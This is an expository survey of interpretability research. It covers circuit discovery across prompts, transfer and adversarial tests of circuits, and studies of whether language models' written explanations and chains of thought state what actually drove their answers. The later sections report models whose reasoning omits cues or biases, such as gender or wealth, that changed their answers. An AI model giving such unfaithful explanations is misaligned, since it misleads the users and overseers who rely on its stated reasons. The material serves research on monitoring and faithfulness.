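An attribution graph describes a single prompt, but researchers usually propose a circuit as the explanation of a whole task, such as naming the indirect object of a sentence. To find one, they collect hundreds of prompts that they regard as examples of the task. A program scores every connection between components by its effect on the output for each prompt, then averages each connection's scores across the prompts. It adds connections to the circuit, starting with the highest-scoring, until the circuit reaches a target faithfulness, often 80 per cent.

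This procedure returns one circuit however many mechanisms the model uses. Suppose the bank's loan model refuses 350 applicants. Ablating the debt component reverses the decision for 200 of them, so its average score is 0.57. Ablating the missed-payments component reverses it for 100, so its average score is 0.29. The program keeps both components, and the resulting circuit reproduces every refusal. Yet 300 of the refusals came from one of the two components acting alone, and neither the circuit nor its score shows this. Averaging can also hide a rare mechanism. If a third component were responsible for only 3 of the refusals, its average score would be below 0.01, and the program might drop it.

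### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated the problem by deliberately mixing two tasks. One was addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which a model reads that the coin is in box A and the pen is in box B, and has to say what box A contains. They looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, and kept the top 5 per cent of connections each time. A negative faithfulness means the circuit does worse than a model with everything ablated.

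| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on each task fails on the other task's prompts, so the model evidently uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. But the circuit found on a mixture of the two does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. A researcher who thought the mixture was one task would see a faithful circuit and might look for a single algorithm behind it.

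The mixed circuit's connections confirm that it combines the two separate circuits. Of its connections, 28 per cent are in both separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 per cent in neither. Because all three circuits are the same size, the mixed one contains only 43 per cent of the addition circuit, yet it is as faithful as that circuit on addition. Much of the addition circuit must therefore be unnecessary, at least when other connections take its place.

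### Variants of the same task

Few researchers would mix addition with questions about boxes by accident. It is easier to overlook separate mechanisms within what looks like one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to a sentence, changing active verbs to passive or replacing names with single letters. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and ran transfer tests on 200 new prompts from another variant of the same task. The measure is how much worse the borrowed circuit does than the variant's own:

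shortfall from i to j = F(circuit i on prompts j) subtracted from F(circuit j on prompts j)

where F is faithfulness. They counted a failure only if the shortfall was larger than the choice of test prompts could explain. Across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they tested 136 pairs of variants:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
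| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of the 136 pairs, 101 come from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that task. Its variants include questions about different positions in a list. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Testing only the first position would not have revealed this drop.

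The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence of different mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for two numbers did not work for three. Adding three numbers may require everything that adding two does, plus something more. If so, the two circuits overlap in mechanism as well as in parts.

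Rai and colleagues estimated the threshold for failure by resampling the test prompts. This doesn't measure how much two circuits would differ if the same search ran twice on fresh prompts from one variant, so some of the smaller one-way failures could come from variation in the search.

### Grouping prompts before the search

If averaging hides separate mechanisms, one remedy is to sort the prompts first and find a circuit for each group, much as CohEx looks for groups of inputs that share feature attributions. The version that Rai and colleagues tested has four steps:

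1. Score every connection for each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, record the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99 per cent of the total score.
3. Compress these records to 20 numbers each and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar records.
4. Run the usual circuit search on each group.

In a test on GPT-2 small, a program sorted a mix of indirect-object sentences and repeated sequences into seven groups without being told which prompts belonged to which task. Every group contained only one task, and its circuit was faithful on that task but had faithfulness close to zero on almost all prompts from the other. Random groups of the same prompts produced circuits that worked on both tasks, so splitting the data did not by itself separate the mechanisms.

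The results were weaker within a task. For the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit had transferred, the program always put the two variants in different groups. But the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants in only four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

In the tests within a task, the researchers also had to tell the program how many groups to form, because its automatic choice produced too many. Someone with a new dataset would not know the right number, and would also have to work out what the prompts in each group have in common and which group a new prompt belongs to. Without that information, the method yields several circuits but no way to tell which prompts each one applies to. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

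### One head, different signals

Two circuits that share a component can still work differently, because the component can respond to different information in each. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces why each attention head attended where it did, which ordinary attribution graphs take as given. For each head, the paper's program looks for a small set of signals whose removal would stop the head from attending there. A signal is the part of one earlier component's output that lies along one direction the head reads.

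They traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object sentence, using 15 wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, depending on whether the correct name came first ("Mary and John … John gave") or second ("John and Mary … John gave"). In Pythia-160M, they formed more and smaller clusters, grouped by wording instead. Inputs that have similar circuits in one model may therefore have different circuits in another.

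GPT-2's name movers are heads that copy the right name to the output. One of them belongs to the circuits for both name orders but receives very different signals in each, a difference that a list of components would not show. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover responds to that mark. The signal can't pick out a name that comes first, so the name mover then relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

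A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63 per cent of those for GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether they fitted the signals. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. They compared circuits by their signals and did not test whether a circuit from one cluster works on sentences from the other.

A second experiment tested mGPT, a multilingual model, on indirect-object sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits used many of the same components in every language, but often different signals. They clustered first by the order of the names and then by language. Closely related languages had more similar circuits. Circuit distance had correlations of 0.83 and 0.88 with two measures of linguistic distance, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

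A model can also use the same components for a task when the prompts are very different. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared instructions ("The capital city of Japan is") with lists of examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). They looked for attention heads whose output, translated into words, names the task, such as "cities" for capitals or "opposite" for antonyms. On average over 17 tasks, 73 per cent of these heads were the same for both styles in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The criterion was lenient, since a head qualified if at least one of its top ten words fitted the task on at least a tenth of the prompts.

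The patching experiments are stronger evidence than the overlap. Yang and colleagues took the heads' average activations from one style of prompt and inserted them while the model processed a prompt that gave no task, such as "Japan:". Activations from instructions and from examples improved the answers by similar amounts, while activations from a related task, such as naming currencies, did not. The improvement varied widely between tasks. The same heads were less active on prompts the model got wrong, and strengthening them corrected some errors. Two prompts can therefore get different answers because they activate the same mechanism to different degrees.

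### Inputs on which known circuits fail

An average score can also hide inputs on which a circuit behaves nothing like the model. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the model: the indirect-object circuit, one that predicts the next parameter in a description of a Python function, and one that completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year.

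Each circuit was tested a million times, by pairing each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations. Each test measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and the circuit's. The divergence is 0 when the two are identical and grows as the circuit assigns lower probability to tokens that have high probability under the model.

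| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python description | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst sentences for the indirect-object circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences but respond to romantic ones. Their data included only eight objects that one person could give another, so other objects may cause similar failures. The later-year circuit did best. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the model's.

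These tests were harsher than the original ones because the replacement activations could come from a sentence with a different place and object, whereas the original dataset changed only the names. Some of the divergence may therefore be due to the replacements. In seven of the ten worst cases for the Python circuit, the replacements came from the same function, which had a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the real prompt did not contain it. This still shows that parts outside the circuit can carry a parameter's name to the output.

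Such a test needs more prompts to rule out rarer failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that, with 1,049 independent samples, the value at the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 95 per cent chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. That value is therefore a likely upper limit on how badly the circuit does on 99 per cent of inputs drawn in the same way. It does not cover the remaining 1 per cent, or kinds of sentence that the tester never drew.

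A tester can also choose inputs that violate an assumption behind the explanation. The indirect-object circuit is supposed to suppress whichever name occurs more than once. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) adds sentences that repeat the correct name too, so that it may occur more often than the wrong one. For such prompts, the described algorithm either gives no clear answer or predicts the wrong name. If the model still answers correctly, the description is incomplete, however well the circuit did on the original sentences.

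### Reuse and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much circuits vary from one input to the next. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, consisting of the 10 per cent of units with the highest scores. The task's shared circuit S contains every unit that appears in at least half of these. Reuse is the share of a prompt's own circuit Cᵢ that belongs to S, averaged over prompts:

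reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

High reuse doesn't guarantee that S covers every mechanism. Suppose the loan model has a third component that turns the signals from the other two into a decision. This component appears in the circuits of all 350 refused applicants, the debt component in 250 and the missed-payments component in 150. S then contains the decision and debt components. Reuse is 81 per cent, even though S lacks the missed-payments component, which is responsible for the 100 refusals that don't involve the debt component.

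Li and Subramani also asked whether a circuit is specific to its task. They ablated the task's shared circuit, measured the fall in accuracy, and subtracted the average fall caused by ablating the circuits for the other five tasks. The difference should be large if the circuit matters mainly for its own task. They ran both tests on five models with two to four billion weights, and scored the units with either integrated gradients or RelP:

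| Units and scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Components, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The components that recur across prompts are largely those the model needs for everything. When circuits were found with integrated gradients, performance on a task fell nearly as much when another task's circuit was ablated as when its own was. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up more than 90 per cent of each circuit. A model has only a few dozen MLP blocks, so circuits that consist mostly of them almost inevitably overlap.

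Neurons showed the opposite pattern. Only a few recurred across prompts, but ablating those few removed about 51 percentage points more of the models' original accuracy than ablating random neurons did. On the indirect-object task, however, ablating the shared neurons left accuracy unchanged.

A model can reuse few neurons from prompt to prompt without using a new mechanism for each one. Different sums contain different numbers, so the neurons that represent them may differ even if the model adds them in the same way. A fixed set of neurons can also work on new inputs, as Arora and colleagues' subject–verb agreement circuits did. The 10 per cent cut-off probably also includes many neurons that contribute little. Learned features did not solve the problem in Gemma 2 2B, where Li and Subramani found them about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent from prompt to prompt.

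The circuits depended more on the scoring method than on the task. The component circuits that integrated gradients and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical and 0 means no shared parts. The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Two researchers could therefore conclude that a model has several mechanisms for a task only because they used different methods.

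### Different circuits for common and rare words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that look different always work differently. In their main task, a model reads five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, after which it should repeat the target. They divided the words into four bands by how often they occur in the model's training text, and added a fifth condition that drew on all four. In each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, they searched for a circuit three times per condition, using new words each time, which produced 75 circuits.

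Circuits for the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits for different bands. The difference was small (0.013 to 0.032) but statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also larger. These results alone might suggest that the models handle rare and common words with different mechanisms.

To test that conclusion, the researchers started with the connections that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. They added the connections found for only one band and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others:

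transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on its own band

The connections added for one frequency band of words also helped with the others, which suggests that they don't serve only rare words. Transfer efficiency ranged from 81 per cent in the smallest model to 97 per cent in the largest. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others, while the same number of random connections raised it by 1.

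Those particular connections were not essential either. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy that the strict common core lacked. Small differences between the prompts seem to have determined which of several redundant connections the search selected.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also patched the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This experiment supports the same conclusion without depending on which connections the search selected.

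The connections specific to a band did have a small advantage on that band, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers ablated by setting activations to zero, but that method left the three largest models barely able to do the task, so an advantage would have been hard to detect. The models also settled on their answers in later layers when the words were rare, so word frequency affects processing in at least one way. In a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, connections again transferred well between bands, with an efficiency of 94 to 99 per cent.

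A failure to find separate mechanisms means little unless the test can detect them when they exist. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt indicated which rule applied. One rule required the model to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and the other required it to recall the final word's memorised partner, whatever the earlier words were. Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating MLP blocks did the reverse.

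The circuit search and transfer tests separated the rules in all six models. Circuits from two searches for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and a transfer efficiency of −6 per cent, so the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This control shows that the method can detect cleanly separated mechanisms in a small model, but it may still miss mechanisms that share most of their parts, as they might in a model trained on ordinary text.

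### Keeping connections that the circuit did not select

How a tester runs a circuit can make it look more complete than it is. Suppose a component sends its output to ten later components, and the circuit includes only one of these ten connections. An edge-level evaluation keeps that connection and ablates the other nine. A source-level evaluation keeps all ten because the component belongs to the circuit, so its score includes the effects of nine connections outside the circuit.

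Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level evaluation on the connections common to all five conditions. In the largest model, these connections had an accuracy of 12 per cent at edge level and about 97 per cent at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. The full circuits in the largest model already scored about 88 per cent at edge level, so source-level evaluation could inflate their scores by at most 12 points.

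Source-level evaluation suits an explanation that claims only that certain components matter, but not one that claims to identify the connections between them. It can also invalidate a transfer test, because two circuits with different connections from the same components become identical when the tester restores every connection from those components.

### Why transfer is better evidence than overlap

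Rai and colleagues found circuits that fail on variants of their own task. Li and Subramani found components that recur across prompts, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits that are largely interchangeable. These findings are compatible because the studies changed different things and compared different units.

| Study | What differed between inputs | Units compared | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
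| Rai and colleagues | Number of items, position, syntax or type of word | Connections | Running one variant's circuit on another |
| Li and Subramani | Individual prompts within a task | Components or neurons | Counting recurring units, then ablating them |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Frequency of the words | Connections | Running one band's circuit or connections on another |

Copying a common word takes the same procedure as copying a rare one, but asking about the eighth object instead of the first, or adding a third person to a sentence, may require a different one. The results of the two transfer studies also agree where their tasks are most alike. One of Rai and colleagues' tasks is to complete a repeated sequence, and all nine pairs of its variants transferred in both directions.

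A circuit may fail to transfer to other inputs even when most of its components are reused there, because a component can take part in several mechanisms. Two circuits may contain the same heads and MLP blocks but connect them differently, or send different signals through the same connections. Counting shared components can't reveal these differences when the components are as large as a whole MLP block.

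The overlap between two circuits is a poor predictor of whether they transfer, even when the units are connections. In the study by Rai and colleagues, pairs of variants in which neither circuit transferred had a median overlap of 0.45. In Pythia-410m, circuits for different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.43, yet circuits from the two rarer bands scored 96.5 per cent on the two more common bands, and circuits from the more common bands scored 91.7 per cent on the rarer ones. The models and search methods differ, so the two overlaps aren't strictly comparable. But within that first study, the median overlap was almost the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and only one way (0.55).

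The overlap between two circuits doesn't reliably show whether they behave alike, because it counts every connection equally. Two circuits can share 95 per cent of their connections and behave differently because one lacks an essential connection. They can also share few connections and behave alike because each contains a different member of a redundant pair, such as the two inputs to an OR gate. A transfer test measures the effect on the output directly.

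A circuit that transfers between variants of a task may still contain more than one mechanism. The circuit for mixed addition and entity-binding prompts worked on both tasks because it contained parts of both mechanisms. Two circuits that each contain everything needed for both variants will transfer in both directions. Testing smaller sets of connections, or patching activations between inputs, can help distinguish one shared mechanism from two in the same circuit.

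One-way failures can arise without two separate mechanisms. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1 per cent on more common ones, but circuits for common words scored only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the connections in the others. Differences in size can't explain the 86 one-way results of Rai and colleagues, who compared circuits of equal size.

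### Several circuits for the same inputs

Even for a fixed set of inputs, there may be no single right circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests every possible circuit in a network small enough to allow it, which computes XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is on). In that network, 85 different circuits gave the right answer for every input. Each had an average of 535.8 interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

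Transfer tests on these inputs could not distinguish between the 85 circuits, because each circuit works on every possible input. Perfect accuracy also doesn't mean that the full network relies on each circuit equally. Removal tests could rule out circuits that omit a redundant part, but they would not show which logic gates the remaining parts represent.

Something similar happens in language models. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search within one frequency band of Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three circuits. Yet across the five models, circuits did about as well on prompts from another search as on prompts from their own, with average accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. A single search therefore can't show whether the model depends on a connection or the search picked it arbitrarily over a substitute. The researchers recommend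 running at least three searches and keeping the connections that most of them find. This gives a more stable circuit, but it may discard connections that affect the output, because each search can pick a different one from a set of substitutes.

### Features that apply to only some prompts

Attribution graphs avoid averaging by explaining one prompt at a time, but their features may not recur in other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A general feature for saying "during" should have been active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them, perhaps because it represented saying "during" in a particular kind of context.

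Features tended to become less general as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder leaves less unexplained partly by splitting general concepts into narrower ones, so a more complete graph for one prompt may be less representative of other prompts. Researchers often compensate by grouping related features by hand, but two prompts may activate different features in the same group, which makes it hard to establish that the model uses the same mechanism for both.

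A transcoder also has weights between its features that are the same for every prompt. In principle, these global weights could describe a mechanism that applies to many inputs. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on addition, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they looked only at features active on at least ten sums, most connections made sense. For example, features for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 promoted features for a sum ending in 5, as did features for 7 and 8. Each of these combinations occurs in only 100 of the 10,000 sums, but the pattern of weights covers the whole set.

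Global weights were mostly hard to interpret outside addition. Many of them connect features that rarely matter to each other in real text, and they leave out the influence that passes through attention. Addition is also unusual because the researchers could run every input in the range and see when each feature was active. Even so, when they labelled features from samples of text, they mistook a feature that responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that responds to any sum ending in 5. The label fitted the examples they had seen, but it wrongly implied that the feature is active for 7 + 8.

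## Explanations that language models give in words

Anyone can ask a language model to explain its answer in plain words. The resulting self-explanation may be a justification written after the answer or reasoning written before it, called a chain of thought. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write at length before they answer. Readers can follow both kinds of self-explanation without access to the model's activations. But the model generates a self-explanation one token at a time, like any other text, and this process doesn't guarantee that the explanation covers what determined the answer.

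Papers on the subject usually call a self-explanation "faithful" if it matches the model's real reasoning. That standard mixes soundness with completeness, so two faithfulness scores may measure different things.

### Adding a cue and looking for it in the explanation

Nobody has a full list of what causes a model's answer, so experimenters add a known cause and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

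In an example inspired by earlier work, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. The model chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70 per cent of the time. Gender clearly affected the choice, but the model's explanations cited age, skills and character and never mentioned gender.

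In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models, using multiple-choice exam questions and six kinds of cue. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a cue and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
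4. Calculate the share of those cases in which the written reasoning acknowledges the cue.

When a cue changed the model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Further training that rewarded only the outcome raised the rates modestly before they levelled off.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. They included Qwen3.5-27B, MiniMax-M2.5 and other models released around the start of 2026. Young used 498 questions and always pointed the cue at a wrong answer. Five kinds of cue, all in words, changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. It also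 depended on the cue:

| What the cue told the model | Share of changed answers with an acknowledgement |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

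DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. These figures therefore do not show that reasoning models came to acknowledge cues more often after 2025.

The measured rate depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. A second procedure searched for telltale phrases, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. It gave a rate of 82.6 per cent on the same 10,276 cases. For the professor cue, the first method gave 53.9 per cent and the second 97.3 per cent. A model can mention the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as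 a reason for its answer, and only the stricter first method treats that as an omission. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), compares three classifiers and treats each as a different definition of faithfulness. Published rates are therefore hard to compare unless the judges applied the same criterion.

Reasoning models usually write their reasoning separately from the answer they show the user. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found a mention of the cue in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the cue in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), models that followed the cue mentioned it in neither the reasoning nor the answer in 11.8 per cent of cases. For most of these models, the final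 answer alone is a much less complete explanation than the answer and the reasoning together.

Cue tests are informative only if the cues change models' answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the tests will lose their signal as models improve, because strong models increasingly ignore such cues. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company reported having no viable dedicated evaluation of faithful reasoning. However, cues still affected Young's open-weight models. Averaged over the kinds of cue, these models switched between 20 and 45 per cent of their answers to the cued option, and the recent Qwen3.5-27B was the most susceptible.

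### Comparing each concept's effect with the explanation

A cue test checks for one artificial cause. Matton and colleagues instead measure the effect of every concept in the original question, such as a candidate's age or a patient's blood pressure. A second language model lists the concepts and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The researchers then compare two quantities for each concept:

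causal effect = average divergence between the model's answers to the altered question and its answers to the original

implied effect = share of explanations that present the concept as a reason for the answer

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure used earlier to compare circuits with models. The score for a question is the correlation between the two quantities across its concepts. The researchers sampled 50 answers per question. Separate estimates would have been very noisy, so they used a statistical model to pool information from similar concepts and questions.

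One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model has to say who is generally incompetent, and it can answer "undetermined".

| Concept | Effect, GPT-3.5 | Implied, GPT-3.5 | Effect, GPT-4o | Implied, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
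| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| The men's wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that it was unclear what the men were doing. But when Matton and colleagues removed the references to wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help, so those references were part of the reason it had declined to choose. The researchers suggest that safety training produced this caution and that the explanations hide its influence.

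GPT-4o scored −0.34 on this question and GPT-3.5 scored 0.72. But GPT-3.5's explanations also omitted wealth almost every time, even though wealth had three quarters as large an effect as the men's actions. Explanations can therefore have a high correlation and still leave out something important. The score also doesn't reflect how often the explanations mention causes overall. If three concepts had effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and the explanations cited them 20, 10 and 0 per cent of the time, the correlation would be 1, although four out of five explanations would omit the largest cause. The separate figures for each concept are more useful than the score for judging completeness.

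On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty intervals overlap so much that this ranking is unreliable. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.50. For one patient, the concept with the largest effect on Claude's answer was her mental state on arrival, but none of its explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs, which had about a fifth as much effect.

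Changing one concept at a time misses redundant causes, just as deleting one input at a time does. For the loan applicant with both faults, each fault would have a causal effect of zero, so an explanation that cited both would appear to make two false claims. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated and suggest changing several at once.

### Predicting answers to related questions

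To test representativeness, a researcher can give a reader the explanation of one answer and ask the reader to predict the model's answers to similar questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, is hard to get in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco rarely eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it said that pork belly was not hard to find.

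The researchers used language models to write related questions for each explanation. Readers then judged whether the explanation, together with common knowledge, implied an answer to each one, and the researchers discarded the questions for which it did not. Two scores describe the rest:

precision = share of the predicted answers that match the model's actual answers

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the remaining questions

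Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", and a researcher tries five related questions:

| Question | Reader's prediction | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No |
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can owls fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Could a robin cross a river? | Yes | Yes |
| Can bats fly? | None possible | Discarded |

Three of the four predictions are right, so precision is 75 per cent. One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of important words two questions share by the number of distinct important words across the two. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can sparrows fly?" share one important word, "fly", out of three, so their similarity is one third. The other two pairs among the first three questions also score one third. The robin question shares no important word with the others, so its three pairs score zero. The average over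 all six pairs is one sixth, so generality is 0.83.

Generality measures the variety of the questions, unlike the coverage of a rule, which is the share of all inputs to which the rule applies. Precision is similar to the precision of an anchor, but the predicted answers can differ from the original answer.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77 to 84 per cent on yes-or-no questions that require several facts, compared with about 50 per cent for blind guessing. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise overall than justifications written after it. Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found an explanation, so training models to give explanations people like may not make those explanations better guides to the model's behaviour.

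Precision can miss an omitted cause because readers discard the questions that an explanation does not settle. "Your debt is high" would also have perfect precision here, because it implies nothing definite about applicants with low debt. The score therefore leaves out the 100 people refused only for missed payments. A test that required a prediction for every similar applicant would expose the omission.

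### Whether explanations improve the predictions

A reader may predict a model's answers well without any explanation, for instance by knowing the right answers. Later studies therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a protocol for doing this with questions about a passage of text. Mayne and colleagues ran a large comparison of this kind on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

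They turned records from seven datasets into questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each related question described another case that differed in at most two features, and in most of the datasets it was a real record. Five other language models predicted the answers to 7,000 such questions. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

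If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is one third, because they supply 10 of the 30 missing points. Explanations from the 18 models gave gains of 11 to 37 per cent, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer twice. Knowing all of Qwen3-32B's most likely answers would have given a gain of only 78 per cent, while its explanations gave 36 per cent.

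Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car could go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Because the explanation omitted gender, it also failed on the next question.

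Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. The gains fell in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. But an outside model that knew only the answer still provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit, so the explanations were useful mostly because they gave a sensible account of why any model might give that answer.

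The evidence from human readers is weaker. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to new yes-or-no questions, each related to an original question. Explanations raised participants' accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They raised accuracy by six percentage points when the researchers had made the new question by adding background facts to the original, but lowered it slightly when GPT-3.5 had written the new question. Some participants abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new question.

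Language models gained much more from the same kind of explanation, with accuracy rising by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But on the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other, so whether a model can stand in for people seems to depend on the task.

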